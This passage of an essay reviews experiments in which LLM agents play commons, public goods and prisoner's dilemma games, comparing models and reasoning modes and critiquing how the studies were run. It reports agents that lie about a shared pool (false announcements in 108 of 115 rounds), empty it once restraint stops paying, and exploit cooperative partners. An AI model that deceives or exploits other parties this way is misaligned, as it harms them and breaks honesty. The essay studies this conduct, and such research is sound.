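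Piatti and colleagues favour poor foresight as the explanation, and they have some evidence for it. They gave each model separate sets of 150 problems and compared its scores with how long its groups survived. Accuracy at calculating the sustainable catch accounted for 76% of the variation in survival time when the model could assume that everyone harvested equally, and 82% when it had to predict what the others would do. A test that asked models how much they would harvest themselves accounted for 92%, but it is less informative because a greedy agent would fail it as well as a confused one. Differences in general ability could also explain all three correlations.

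The goal in the prompt is a bigger difficulty. Piatti and colleagues say they avoided priming the models towards cooperation or greed, but they told them that each fisher wants to optimize his income "in the long run over many months", without mentioning that the simulation stops after twelve. An agent that maximized only its own income would therefore have good reason to protect the lake. If it demanded all 100 tons in the first month while the others asked for 10 each, it would get about 60 tons and then nothing, compared with 120 tons over a year of restraint. So a better model that preserves the fish stock has shown that it can plan, but it may give no more weight to the other fishers' income than the model that failed.

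One of the original experiments did change the motive. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer who wanted only to make money and did not care whether any fish remained. GPT-4o's overall survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. The lake survived every run, and in one of them the other agents talked the newcomer into smaller catches, but the pasture and the river collapsed every time. An agent unwilling to conserve can therefore lower survival in GovSim, but this result doesn't show whether the agents in the ordinary version were unwilling.

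### Newer models, trust and overloads

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran GovSim's fishery with four newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. They changed only the prompt, adding statements about how the agents regarded, trusted or influenced one another. For each model and type of relation, they compared groups of three with entirely positive relations to groups of three with entirely negative ones. Groups with positive relations scored clearly higher on a combined measure of sustainability in ten of the 12 comparisons. In groups of five, positive statements hardly changed GPT-4.1's results compared with a prompt that didn't mention relations, often improved Llama's, and sometimes improved and sometimes worsened those of the other two models.

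Poor arithmetic can't easily explain these results, because the statements contain no information about fish. The results don't prove that the agents care about one another either, because hostile relations give an agent reason to expect that its neighbours will empty the lake, and an agent that expects this has a selfish reason to fish now. The lake's survival depends on what agents believe about the others as well as on foresight and goodwill.

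*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) seems at first to offer better support for the pessimistic view of capability. Its agents repeatedly decide, without communicating, whether to request one unit of a limited resource such as power or bandwidth. With four agents and two units available, the larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, three or more would have requested a unit, overloading the system, in 31.25% of rounds (5 of 16 equally likely outcomes).

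However, their game doesn't test whether agents can foresee what will happen to a stock or are willing to conserve it, because the same capacity is available every round, whatever happened before. An agent gains a point if it requests the resource when there is room or stays away when there is an overload, and otherwise it loses a point. A selfish agent that expects a crowd should therefore stay away. Three of the agents requested the resource every round and never received it, a failure to coordinate that hurt them as much as anyone.

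The comparison by model size is also unreliable. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their runs differed in other ways, including the personalities they assigned to agents. In groups of three with one unit available, cautious agents overloaded the system 25% of the time and optimistic ones 89%. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. Nineteen of the 20 agents in the large-model runs with four players fell into a group whose members took part in overloads in about 21% of rounds on average. If these runs produced the 72.5% figure, the average for those 20 agents should be above 50%, since an overload requires requests from at least three of the four players. The study is a reasonable warning that similar agents can all rush for the same resource, but weak evidence that stronger models do so more often.

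### When one agent can take everything

The most useful test is in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), which adapts an earlier experiment with people. Four agents share a pool of $120 for twelve rounds, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120. The agents can't talk, and they know how many rounds remain. In each round an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. Taking $3 therefore earns the taker $1 but costs every agent, including the taker, 75 cents.

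In the basic version, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" chooses after seeing what the other three took, but has the same $30 limit. A "king" also goes last and can take everything that is left. In a final version, the king first tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it. The table gives survival rates over five runs for the six models in Borah's main comparison.

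| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The change of game probably explains much of the large apparent improvement since 2024 in the first column. GPT-4o-mini survived every run with equal agents in Borah's game, but Curvo and colleagues found that it did poorly in GovSim's fishery. Borah's agents earn something each round from whatever they leave in the pool, which makes restraint more attractive than it is in the fishery.

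Some differences between the models also appear only when power is unequal. Five of the six have identical scores in the first column, but those five range from 0% to 100% once there is a king. Being newer did not help GPT-5, which lost every run with a king, while the older GPT-4o lost none.

Borah argues that the collapses don't come from poor reasoning, because the models did well on separate tests of it. All six scored between 92% and 96% when asked to choose between taking as much as possible at once and a sustainable strategy that paid more over several rounds. GPT-4o-mini got every question right on a test of choosing a sustainable amount, but as king it took 96% of the money it found in the pool and ended every run in the first round.

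But a grab like that makes no sense for a selfish king either. If the other three each take their sustainable share of $15, $75 remains. A king who takes all of it earns $25 and effectively ends the game. If he takes only $15, he earns $5 from that and another $15 from the $60 left behind. He can repeat this $20 gain every round, earning at least $240 over twelve rounds. GPT-4o-mini could evidently recognise the better strategy in a test question and still not follow it when playing. A benchmark of reasoning ability would not detect this failure of foresight in practice.

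GPT-5 is harder to classify because its subordinate agents also took too much, typically starting around the second round. They sometimes said they did this because cooperation was futile with an unrestrained king. A patient king has less to gain from restraint if the others are already depleting the pool.

The GPT-4o runs most clearly distinguish patience from goodwill. In the runs that Borah examined most closely, the king took about $15 in the eleventh round and about $75 in the twelfth. In the last round, it explained that sustainability no longer mattered because the pool would not regrow, and the subordinate agents gave the same reason. A stated reason is weak evidence alone, but here the behaviour changed exactly when restraint could no longer increase later earnings. An agent that valued the others' earnings as much as its own would have left the money in the pool.

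Equal agents may also have emptied the pool in the final round. Llama-3.3-70B's groups earned a total of $920 in every run of the basic version. Four agents earn $80 a round between them if they take their sustainable shares, and $40 if they empty the pool. They would therefore earn $920 by taking sustainable shares for eleven rounds and emptying the pool in the twelfth, compared with $960 for twelve sustainable rounds. One of Borah's tables also shows these agents exceeding their fair share in 8.3% of decisions, which is one round in twelve. Another table reports no over-extraction in this version, so one of the two must be wrong, but the earnings are consistent with the first.

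Agents that conserve only while they expect to benefit can therefore achieve a 100% survival rate. Such agents might maintain a shared resource for years in a business with no planned end, then deplete it when a contract is about to expire. GovSim would not reveal this, because its agents never learn which month is the last.

When the king could misreport the pool, the models made false announcements in 108 of 115 rounds. This did not shorten survival significantly compared with an honest king who also had no limit on what he could take. Replacing the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made little difference to the two models that Borah tested. Limiting how much could be taken mattered far more. Groups lasted 8.2 rounds on average with the boss's $30 limit, compared with 4.5 under a king. When Borah paired the runs by model and random seed, the limit prolonged survival in 22 of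 30 pairs and shortened it in one.

That finding shows the direction of the effect, and a marketplace could apply it without knowing whether its agents are short-sighted or selfish, because a cap restrains both. The marketplace would still have to set the cap low enough to preserve the pool. GPT-4o-mini's groups lasted more than four rounds under a boss, compared with one under a king, but they lost the pool in every run.

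## The same kinds of game played by successive model generations

Newer models have often replaced the ones tested by the time a firm acts on a published experiment, so a result for one model is useful mainly as a forecast about its successors. Researchers have now run prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games on enough model generations to check some of these forecasts.

### From forgiving models to free-riding ones

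In *Nicer than humans* (2025), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma against opponents that defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and were especially forgiving if the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 mostly defected unless the opponent always cooperated. The opponents' moves didn't depend on the model's, so cooperating after a defection could only lower the model's score.

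Forecasts of Llama 3's behavior based on Llama 2 would have been wrong, and forecasts of the next Llama models based on Llama 3 would have looked wrong too. In early 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their public goods game with seven copies of each model, and Llama-3.3-70B gave more than any other model. At the start of each of the 15 rounds, every agent joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions. The agents then decided how many of their 20 tokens to give to their group's fund. Afterwards, members of the sanctioning group could spend tokens from a separate allowance of 20. Each token spent either added 1 token to another member's payoff or removed 3.

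| Model | Type | Average contribution (of 20) | Decisions to give 5 or less | Choices of the sanctioning group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
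| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The two Llama results may not conflict. Llama 3 cooperated with opponents that always cooperated, and Llama-3.3-70B's partners were copies of itself that gave nearly everything. A tendency to cooperate with reliable cooperators would produce both results, so the opponents may explain the difference better than the change of model.

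Llama-3.3-70B also gave about as much as people did in the experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted, where the average was 18.3 tokens. But people punished about five times for every three rewards, while Llama-3.3-70B punished about once for every 17 rewards. Groups of Llama-3.3-70B agents might therefore cope badly with a determined free-rider, although none appeared in self-play.

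Large contributions did not always make a group better off. GPT-4o-mini's agents gave 14.9 tokens on average, which should have earned each about 49 tokens a round, including the sanctioning allowance. They earned 41.4 because each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target. Agents running o3-mini at low effort gave much less and still earned 43.7. Ranking these two models by contributions therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by earnings.

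### Does reasoning cause free-riding?

Every ordinary model in the table gave more on average than every reasoning model. The probability of this happening by chance would be only 1 in 126 if the nine entries were independent, but they are far from independent, since all five reasoning entries are OpenAI models and three are o3-mini. OpenAI's two ordinary models also gave more than its reasoning models, so the company alone can't explain the gap. But o1-mini and GPT-4o differ in size and training as well as in how much reasoning they do before answering.

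The o3-mini results are a better test because only the amount of reasoning changes, and average contributions rose with it. At low and medium effort, the agents mostly gave about 10 tokens, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe as rigid rule-following. At high effort, they gave at least 15 tokens in two-thirds of decisions and 5 or fewer in nearly a third. More reasoning seems to have made contributions more extreme without lowering the average, but this reading is tentative because the high-effort result comes from one group of seven agents reacting to one another.

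In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found that GPT-4o cooperated less in a public goods game when asked to reason in steps or reflect before choosing. They also compared released models with and without built-in reasoning across six games, and the reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce cooperation.

In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected in single-round dilemmas with or without reasoning, so reasoning could hardly lower its cooperation further. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it averaged 1.77 points a round both with and without reasoning.

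Reasoning can reduce cooperation, but the effect is too inconsistent for us to predict how a new model will behave just from knowing that it reasons. The inconsistency may come partly from differences between the games, because careful thought favours defection in a one-round dilemma but can favour cooperation in a repeated game or one with sanctions.

### Near-universal defection, and what the prompts asked for

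In *CoopEval* (Tewolde et al., 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash defected nearly every time in one-round games. The older GPT-4o was the only model tested that did not. These results seem to refute what the free-riding results from early 2025 suggested, that models without built-in reasoning would go on cooperating.

The newer models rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average score equals 1 plus the cooperation rate. The average was 1.097, so the players cooperated just under 10% of the time. GPT-4o was one of the six players and cooperated about half the time, which accounts for roughly 8 of those 10 percentage points.

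Together, the studies appear to show a decline in cooperation, from models that forgave too much to models that don't cooperate at all. But the game, the number of rounds and the instructions changed along with the models. Both later studies included GPT-4o, so its results give some idea of how much those changes matter.

| | Game with sanctions | *CoopEval*'s public goods game, played once |
|---|---|---|
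| Players | 7 | 3 |
| Giver's own return per token | about 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Rounds | 15 | 1 |
| Other players | Copies of GPT-4o | All combinations of the six models |
| Goal in the prompt | None | Maximize your own total points |
| GPT-4o's free-riding | 0% | About 80% |

GPT-4o never free-rode in one study but did so about 80% of the time in *CoopEval*, a bigger difference than between GPT-4o and o1-mini in the game with sanctions. The two studies used versions of GPT-4o released three months apart, which could explain some of the difference. The size of the sacrifice can't explain it, because the model had to give up less to cooperate in *CoopEval*. When results for one model vary this much between studies, a lower cooperation rate in a later study is very weak evidence that models have become less cooperative.

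Newer models may defect more in *CoopEval* partly because they are better at following the instruction to maximize their own points, which calls for defection in a one-round dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues chose this instruction to find out which rules lead selfish agents to cooperate. Because of it, their one-round results are a poor measure of what a model does when nobody has told it to be selfish.

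The prompts in the game with sanctions set no goal, but they weren't neutral. They showed each agent its accumulated payoff and its rank in past rounds, and told it to "reason deeply about the best strategy" when it chose a group. Before sanctions, a free-rider always earns more than the contributors in its own group, so showing the rank could encourage free-riding, but Llama-3.3-70B still gave nearly everything.

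Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini with the game described as a community project. Llama still gave nearly everything, while o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% of decisions to 46%. Llama also remained more cooperative than o1-mini when the researchers changed the endowment, the cost of punishment and the factor that multiplied the fund. Most of these tests were single runs. The results suggest that a large gap between two models can survive moderate changes to one game, but they provide no evidence about newer models or a different game.

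Researchers could better distinguish changes in the models from changes in the instructions by running the newer models through the game with sanctions under its original prompts, or by removing the selfish goal from *CoopEval*.

GPT-4o's cooperation in *CoopEval* may have been a mistake rather than goodwill. Each model submitted a probability for every action, and a program drew the move from those probabilities. Tewolde and colleagues found examples in which GPT-4o recognised that one action was always better but still spread its probabilities to "stay unpredictable". A successor that stopped making this mistake would cooperate less without being more selfish.

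### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Most of *CoopEval* examines how selfish agents play under rules that can reward cooperation. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, Tewolde and colleagues used two games that take more steps to reason through. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. Otherwise, both get the lower number, plus 2 points for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Each player gains by naming one less than the other until both name 2, although each would get 5 points if both named 5. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

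The researchers added four mechanisms:

- **Repetition** keeps the same players together from round to round.
- **Reputation** gives each agent new partners every round but shows it their past moves. A fuller version also shows the records of the players those partners had met, which helps to distinguish an unprovoked defection from a punishment.
- **A mediator** is a program that plays for any agent that delegates its move. Everyone knows its rules in advance.
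- **A contract** moves points between players according to what they do, and applies only if all of them sign.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on which one to use. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. An agent that delegates gets 2 points if the other player delegates too, and otherwise gets what it would have got by defecting. A contract could make a defector give the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating would be better whatever the other player did.

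The table gives the average scores on a common scale, where 0% is what the players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% |
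| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% |

Models that defected almost every time in a single round captured more than three-quarters of the possible gain when they played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Their prompts still told them to maximize their own points, and they most often gave that goal as the reason for their choices. Near-universal defection in a single round therefore poorly predicts how much even the same model, with the same selfish goal, would cooperate in a long business relationship.

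Repetition, mediators and contracts raised scores in all four games, which is the best evidence here about the direction of effects. Theory predicts that these mechanisms can support cooperation whichever model is playing, but they don't guarantee it, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under each of them. Theory didn't predict how poorly reputation would do. Reputation did no better than a single round in the traveler's dilemma, and showing the fuller record didn't help in any game.

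In games with reputation, agents also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Tewolde and colleagues contrast reputation's weak effect with a 2001 experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, which suggested that people give more when a third party repays them than when the recipient does. The comparison is loose because that experiment used a different kind of reputation.

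Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma under the simpler form of reputation fell from 54% to 41% and then 32% as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.8 and then 0.9. This seems to contradict theory, because a longer expected future should make a good reputation more valuable. However, the scoring may explain some of the fall. The researchers ran a set number of rounds and weighted each round by the chance that play would have reached it, so a higher continuation probability gave later rounds more weight. If cooperation declined over the rounds as bad records accumulated, the reported rate would fall as the probability rose, even if the agents' behavior didn't change.

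### Why selection raised cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users who switch to whichever model earns more. The six models began with equal shares of the population. Over 1,000 steps, models that earned more than average gained share and the others lost it. With no mechanism, the average score fell from 7% of the possible gain to 2%. With repetition it rose from 59% to 99%, and with mediators and with contracts to almost exactly 100%.

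This happened because the mechanisms change which behaviour earns more. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, if half the population always cooperates and half always defects, the cooperators average 1 point and the defectors 2, so selection removes the cooperators. The result changes if the game continues after each round with probability 0.8 and the cooperators use grim trigger, meaning they stop cooperating for good once the other player defects. Two grim-trigger players then expect 10 points each, and two defectors expect 5 each. When a defector meets a grim-trigger player, the defector expects 7 and the grim-trigger player 4. In an even split, the grim-trigger players average 7 points and the defectors 6, so selection for individual payoff removes the defectors.

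The outcome depends on the starting mix of strategies, though. Grim-trigger players outscore defectors only if they make up more than a quarter of the population. If they start at 10%, they average 4.6 points against the defectors' 5.2, and selection eliminates them. The six models in *CoopEval* already cooperated a good deal under repetition when the simulation began. Under the same rules, defection could win in a market that starts with few agents willing to reciprocate.

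Some of the improvement also came from removing poor players. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when that was the better choice, and selection reduced their weight in the average. The simulation changed each model's share of the population, not its behaviour, so it resembles customers switching suppliers more than it resembles further training. The researchers did not run it for reputation, the mechanism with the most room for improvement.

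### A ranking that depends on the company

GPT-4o was the most cooperative model in the one-round games, but on average it earned the least under repetition, mediators and contracts, which are meant to support cooperation. A buyer who chose it for its cooperation in one-round games would have picked the model least able to benefit from these mechanisms.

*CoopEval* ranks models by points earned, however, and points can come from exploiting others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of the full-cooperation payoff under contracts, which is possible only if other players received less than 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice. Its score rose to 80% after selection reduced the share of models that exploited it. In one public goods run with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest score and finished with the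 second-lowest as the population changed. A new generation of models also changes the population, so a model's rank can change even if nobody has updated it.

### Holding the family fixed

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) avoided many of these confounds by testing six sizes of a single model family, Qwen 2.5, in the same game. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. Groups of four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each agent had 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. Teo also varied the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the models' answers, the numerical precision of their stored parameters, and whether they had been trained to follow instructions. The study is a single-author working draft. All its models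 belong to one generation, so it does not test the changes in data and training methods that a new generation usually brings.

Size had no clear effect on first-round contributions. Larger models gave somewhat less in the second half of the game, but Teo's regression implies a drop of only about 0.6 tokens for each fourfold increase in size. Instruction tuning affected contributions more than size did. The instruction-tuned models' final-round contributions, with neutral wording and no punishment, show that a buyer who extrapolated from smaller models could be badly wrong.

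| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average final contribution (of 20) | 9.8 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

The largest model contributed the least, though someone who had tested only the four smallest would probably have expected it to be generous. The rank correlation between size and contribution is −0.14, so there is no steady decline to project onto a larger model.

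The models' reactions to other players changed more regularly with model size. Teo told individual models how much the other players would give and measured how much more each model gave for each extra token from the others. At the lowest randomness setting, the increase was 0.21 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.31 for the 7-billion model and 0.55 for the 32-billion model. Larger models responded more at all five settings, and the largest was close to the range of 0.5 to 0.7 that Teo gives for people who cooperate conditionally. A larger model in this family could therefore be less generous on average and still respond more to others' generosity.

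Only the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model responded to what the prompt said about the game's length. It gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when told each round had an 80% chance of leading to another than when told there would be ten rounds. Smaller models gave about the same either way. A marketplace operator who tested open-ended contracts on a smaller model would have concluded that such contracts don't help, and would have been wrong about the largest model in the same family.

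Even that model kept contributing when the prompt announced the final round, at four of the five randomness settings. Teo takes this as evidence that it recalls a suitable response to a type of game instead of working backwards from the end. The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, that the model has some preference for cooperating that doesn't depend on future rewards. Teo notes that more capable models in a benchmark by Affonso do defect in the last round, and GPT-4o, playing the king in Borah's game, took far more in the last round than in the one before. A trial with the Qwen model would not have predicted either result.

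## Five hundred rounds: how visible history changes cooperation

The repeated games described so far mostly ran for about ten or fifteen rounds, and some showed agents only the last three or five. An agent that deals with the same supplier every day for a year builds a much longer record, and its operator has to decide how much of that record the agent sees. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran games of up to 500 rounds with different history limits and found that agents that could see more of the past usually cooperated less.

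### What the agents saw and did

Liu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models in the same four kinds of game as *CoopEval*. Two or three copies of one model played together, with visible history limited to 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and each combination had three runs. The researchers prompted every agent to maximize its total payoff in the long run and to reason briefly before choosing, and told it that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another.

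With a 99% continuation probability, even a selfish agent has good reason to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0 points, always cooperating with a grim-trigger partner earns about twice as much as defecting immediately. The other three games also have cooperative equilibria at this probability.

The table gives cooperation rates for eight of the 28 pairs of model and game.

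| Model and game | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4% | 82.8% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2% | 100% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
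| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5% | 21.8% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout, traveler's dilemma | 35.2% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 97.4% | 100% |

Without history, cooperation was below 50% in 24 of the 28 pairs, as theory suggests, since players can't punish a defection they can't see. One or two visible rounds usually raised it sharply. Liu and colleagues count 18 pairs in which cooperation then fell as the limit on visible rounds grew. They call the other ten immune because cooperation stayed at or above 95%, but this is true only for limits of two or more rounds, and even in that range Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game dipped to 90.2% at a limit of ten.

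The 18 falls in cooperation between history limits of 2 and 80 range from 3 to 85 percentage points. Some are less serious than they look. In the traveler's dilemma, only naming the highest number, 5, counts as cooperation. Qwen's cooperation rate fell from 88.9% to 8.0%, but its agents still earned 3.97 points a round, about what they would get if both named 4. They kept roughly two-thirds of the possible gain over full defection, which yields 2 points a round.

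The direction is consistent, though, since cooperation did not rise by more than about one point in any of the 28 pairs between limits of 2 and 80. The rankings of the seven models were less stable, with a rank correlation between the two limits of only 0.54 in the trust game and 0.57 in the public goods game. The models and rules are the same at both limits, so a ranking of agents with short histories can be a poor predictor of their ranking in the same game with long ones. Earlier experiments that showed models three or five rounds probably measured many of them near their most cooperative.

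### One defection, kept in view

Suppose one of two cooperating agents defects in round 10, perhaps only because a model's answers are partly random, and the other retaliates in round 11. If both have a history limit of 2 and cooperate in rounds 12 and 13, neither defection is visible in round 14, and they keep cooperating. With a limit of 80, the retaliation stays in the prompt until round 91. Any further defection in that time adds to the record and makes the next one more likely.

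Gemma-3-12B's stated reasons in the trust game fit this account. With two visible rounds, one agent decided to try cooperating after a defection to break the pattern. By round 256 of a game with 80 visible rounds, an agent saw that its partner kept defecting and concluded that it should keep defecting too.

In game theory, a longer visible history need not change how much agents cooperate. Two agents that cooperate only if both cooperated in the previous round need to see just that round to sustain cooperation, and an agent shown 80 rounds could ignore all but the latest. The cooperative equilibrium therefore still exists when the record is longer, but the longer record can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

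If cooperation and defection both reinforce themselves, separate runs should end up far apart. GPT-OSS-120B's three runs of the traveler's dilemma at a limit of 40 averaged 34% cooperation, with a standard deviation of 47 points. One run must have cooperated almost throughout and the other two hardly at all, so none was close to the average. With so much variation, three runs are too few to measure some of these rates well. Liu and colleagues report 5.2% cooperation for GPT-OSS-20B in the public goods game at a limit of 80, but 21.2% for the same condition in a separate comparison.

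Liu and colleagues also counted words in the agents' reasoning. When the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common, while cooperative words became rarer, by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that the agents lose sight of future benefits more than they become suspicious. But their list of forward-looking terms includes phrases such as "maintain cooperation", which an agent is likely to write when it is about to cooperate, so the word counts may reflect the choice rather than explain it.

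### Rewriting the past

In a better test, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of the trust game visible but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The prompt stayed the same length, so any change in behaviour had to come from its content.

| Model | 2 rounds visible, all real | 80 visible, 2 real | 80 visible, 20 real | 80 visible, all real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
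| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 97.4% | 53.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0% | 87.9% | 45.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 84.0% | 24.8% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 34.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 36.3% | 18.4% | 3.4% |

All five models cooperated more when shown 78 invented cooperative rounds and two real ones than when shown the two real rounds alone, which rules out the idea that long prompts simply confuse them. A long history therefore supports or undermines cooperation depending on whether it records cooperation or defection.

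The test doesn't show why the record has this effect. An agent might be retaliating for its partner's past defections, or it might just be continuing whatever pattern fills the prompt, as language models tend to do. The invented rounds both remove the partner's defections and add 78 examples of cooperation. In another test, with the traveler's dilemma, Liu and colleagues invented a mixture of fully cooperative and fully uncooperative rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1% of the time with the mixture and 41.8% when all the invented rounds were cooperative, but retaliation and imitation would both produce that difference. A record in which the partner always cooperated and only the agent defected could separate the two explanations, because the agent could imitate its own defections but would have no reason to retaliate.

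A deployed agent that holds grudges might respond to compensation or a credible promise, while one that copies patterns might need to see a different history of play.

Liu and colleagues also paired agents with different history limits. In the public goods game, one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a limit of 2 contributed 37.7% of the time, while its two partners with limits of 80 contributed 5.0%. The gap was 22 points for Mistral-7B, 5 for Gemma and about 1 for Llama-4-Scout. Llama-4-Scout's groups contributed more with two long-memory members (90.1%) than with none (82.6%), but much less when all three had long memories (45.8%). This pattern is hard to reconcile with the claim that one long-memory agent spreads distrust to the rest.

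### Taking away the written reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested whether deliberation reduces cooperation by asking the agents for a move with no explanation. In the most striking case, the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time with written reasoning and 100% without it. But their summary shows only the game with the largest difference for each model. Across all 28 comparisons with 80 visible rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in four and the same in seven.

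Removing the reasoning also didn't always remove the effect of history. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 71.5 points when the limit on visible rounds rose from 2 to 80, both with and without written reasoning. OpenAI built the GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, so an instruction to print only a move may not have stopped them from reasoning. That can't explain Gemma's behavior in the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, Gemma contributed 53% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and never when it didn't.

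The results at a limit of three rounds look wrong. Without reasoning, Gemma's public goods contributions were 0% at a limit of two rounds, 79.2% at three and 0% at five. Several other models' rates also jump at three rounds to roughly what they are with reasoning, then jump back. Liu and colleagues may have run or recorded that condition incorrectly.

Explicit reasoning can therefore contribute to the drop in cooperation, as it did in some of the public goods experiments on reasoning models, but a long history can reduce cooperation without it. Both results come from fully trained models. *Coopshift* (2026) examines whether the effect of history differs between stages of training.

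### Training a model to look ahead

The last test tried to change the supposed cause directly. Liu and colleagues collected reasoning that six models had written during the public goods game, then used keywords and a second language model to select passages that focused on the future. They trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 of these passages by adding a small set of adjustable weights to it. With 80 rounds of history visible, its cooperation rate in the public goods game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. The rate also rose in the games it had not trained on, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma.

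Liu and colleagues did not select passages by the move that followed, but 98% of the selected passages ended in cooperation. The model could have learned to look ahead and cooperated as a result, or it could have learned only to cooperate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

They argue that transfer to other games makes simple copying of moves unlikely. This argument is weak for two of the three games. The main text says that the prisoner's dilemma used labels absent from the training data, but the prompts in the appendix call the cooperative move "A0" in the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the public goods game. A model that had learned only to answer "A0" would cooperate in all of these games. The traveler's dilemma is a real test, because "A0" there is the lowest number. The trained model mostly named the highest, although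 some runs at three of the history limits collapsed into undercutting.

So the training probably taught more than a label, but it may have taught a general habit of cooperating rather than foresight. Training a second copy on passages that justify cooperation by looking backwards would help to tell these apart. So would playing the trained model against an opponent that always defects, since an agent that thinks ahead should eventually stop cooperating with it. Self-play can't reveal the difference, because a model that cooperates unconditionally also scores 100% against itself.

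### The same direction in a crowd

In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) found a similar decline in a quite different setting. They placed 100 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on a flat map for 500 steps. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with nearby agents and could move towards or away from each other. Each agent saw at most its last three encounters with each neighbour.

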